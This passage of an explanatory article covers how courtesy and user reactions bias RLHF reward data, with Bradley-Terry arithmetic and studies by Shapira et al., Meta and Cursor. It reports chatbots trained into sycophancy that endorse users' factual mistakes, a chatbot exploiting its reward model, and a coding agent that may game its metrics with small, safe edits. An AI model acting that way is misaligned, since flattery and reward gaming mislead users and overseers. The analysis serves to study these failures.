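A difference of 0 gives each reply a 50% chance, and a difference of 1 gives A a 73% chance. Substituting r = q + b for each reply gives

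P(A preferred to B) = σ[(q_A + b_A) − (q_B + b_B)] = σ[(q_A − q_B) + (b_A − b_B)]

Courtesy that both replies receive equally cancels out here too. But if one reply's behaviour draws extra courtesy, that extra remains, and the fitted reward includes it as if it were quality.

Suppose A is a plain, accurate answer with q = 1.4, and B is a cheerful but slightly worse one with q = 1.0. On Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots and vote, very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which suggests that ln(0.64/0.36) ≈ 0.58 is a plausible size for the bonus.

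| Inflation | b_A | b_B | r_A − r_B | Chance that people prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Equal courtesy | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Extra 0.58 for the cheerful answer | 1 | 1.58 | −0.18 | 46% |

With that bonus against it, the plain answer would need to be good enough to win 64% of comparisons on merit just to tie. The 0.58 doesn't measure courtesy toward the chatbot, because cheerful replies may also differ in quality, and people vote on a website instead of answering the chatbot. Warmth doesn't always win, either. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

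A preference of 54% to 46% looks harmless, but training can enlarge it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard result for a chatbot that maximises reward while staying close to its original behaviour. Its new probability of giving reply y is proportional to

π_base(y) · e^(β r(y))

Here π_base(y) is the original probability and β is the strength of the training. If the chatbot first gave A and B equally often, a reward gap of 0.18 makes it choose B 54% of the time at β = 1, 86% at β = 10 and 97% at β = 20. With strong training, a nearly even split among raters can therefore produce a chatbot that nearly always gives the cheerful answer.

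Shapira and colleagues also checked how often existing reward models score agreement above accuracy. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, a chatbot wrote 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. When a chatbot then drafted several replies and kept the one with the highest score, it agreed with the user more often on those questions and less often on the rest.

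One explanation Shapira and colleagues offer is that annotators may prefer the reply that saves the user's face, even when they know the user is wrong. The annotator is then being polite to another person through the machine, rather than to the machine itself. Annotators may also share the user's mistake, and Shapira and colleagues don't measure how much each explanation contributes.

Asking several raters doesn't remove a bias they share, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes of quality checks based on agreement. It can make the bias worse. Suppose three people independently compare the two answers in the example, each with a 54% chance of preferring B, and the designer keeps only unanimous verdicts. B then wins about 63% of the remaining comparisons, because requiring three matching votes triples the difference of 0.18.

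Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how replies compare, so percentages of these rewards can mislead. The Meta researchers describe the fall in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but adding 10 to every score would change those figures while leaving the differences between scores the same. If the scores are on the formula's scale, the gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version means that, under the helpfulness model, a typical baseline reply has about a 56% chance of being preferred to a typical aggressive one.

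### What a shared prompt removes

Comparisons also remove the effect of the situation on a reaction, s, such as the good mood at the end of a pleasant chat. When both replies answer the same message, s is the same for each and cancels, as courtesy does when it is equal. Hearts come from separate conversations, where a farewell usually appears together with a high s. A reward model trained on hearts can therefore learn to score the word "bye" highly, even after a greeting, because of hearts that came from the occasion.

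The Meta researchers tested whether reactions to single replies could replace comparisons. They took a public set of paired replies, kept a random reply from each pair, and labelled it good if annotators had preferred it and bad if not. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better reply than one trained on the pairs, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples.

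This result is reassuring about the method, but it doesn't show that hearts work as labels. The labels in the test came from comparisons, so every prompt was equally likely to have a good or a bad one. The prompt therefore couldn't predict the label, whereas it can when users save their hearts for the end of a conversation.

Designers can also try to subtract the effect of manner from the comparisons. Arena does this for its rankings by adding style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

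P(A preferred to B) = σ[(strength of A − strength of B) + c · (style of A − style of B)]

Style can be the length of a reply or its use of headings and lists, and c is estimated from the votes. A later version included emojis and tone. With these controls, the expressive models Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental fell in the rankings and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. The correction also takes away deserved credit. If cheerful replies are more useful to someone who is upset, the formula still counts their advantage as style.

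Annotators' comparisons may be safer than users' raw approval. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite the harmful kinds of help they had studied. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies then chose among them. The share of harmful replies among those chosen changed little when the model had more to choose from. It did not favour such replies as strongly as the thumbs data would suggest, but it didn't discourage them either.

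### Reaction data since then

Meta has become more cautious with reactions. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model for the company's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They built programs to predict hearts, thumbs-ups, thumbs-downs, written feedback and whether the user would send another message within ten minutes. They kept only the predictions for thumbs-ups and further messages, and used them only as additional scores for ranking replies. The main reward came from annotators who compared replies.

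Their reasons closely match the earlier failure. Users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases like "have a good night" are common, a pattern called ending bias. Users also tended to ignore a clarifying question and reward the final answer it led to. A program trained on thumbs-ups therefore favored long answers over clarifying questions, which may be why the Love-trained chatbots had stopped asking them. The programs also gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns.

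Using reactions only for ranking is not a complete safeguard, since the Love-trained chatbot also learned from the highest-ranked of several replies. The more important difference is probably that the newer system scores the same replies with both the annotators' reward and the reaction scores, so a charming but useless goodbye has to do well on both.

Comparisons between replies caused trouble as well. One reward model scored version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. When real users tried version 12, a measure of their engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues have since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning that the chatbot is exploiting its reward model. The annotators were also choosing the more engaging reply, which isn't necessarily the more honest or useful.

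The software company Cursor rewards its coding agent based on what users do with the agent's work, and can train and release an improved version in about five hours. In live tests, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Programmers are unlikely to keep broken code out of politeness, so courtesy should have little effect on the first measure. The agent could still improve that measure by attempting only small, safe edits, and the second would improve if users were too polite to complain.
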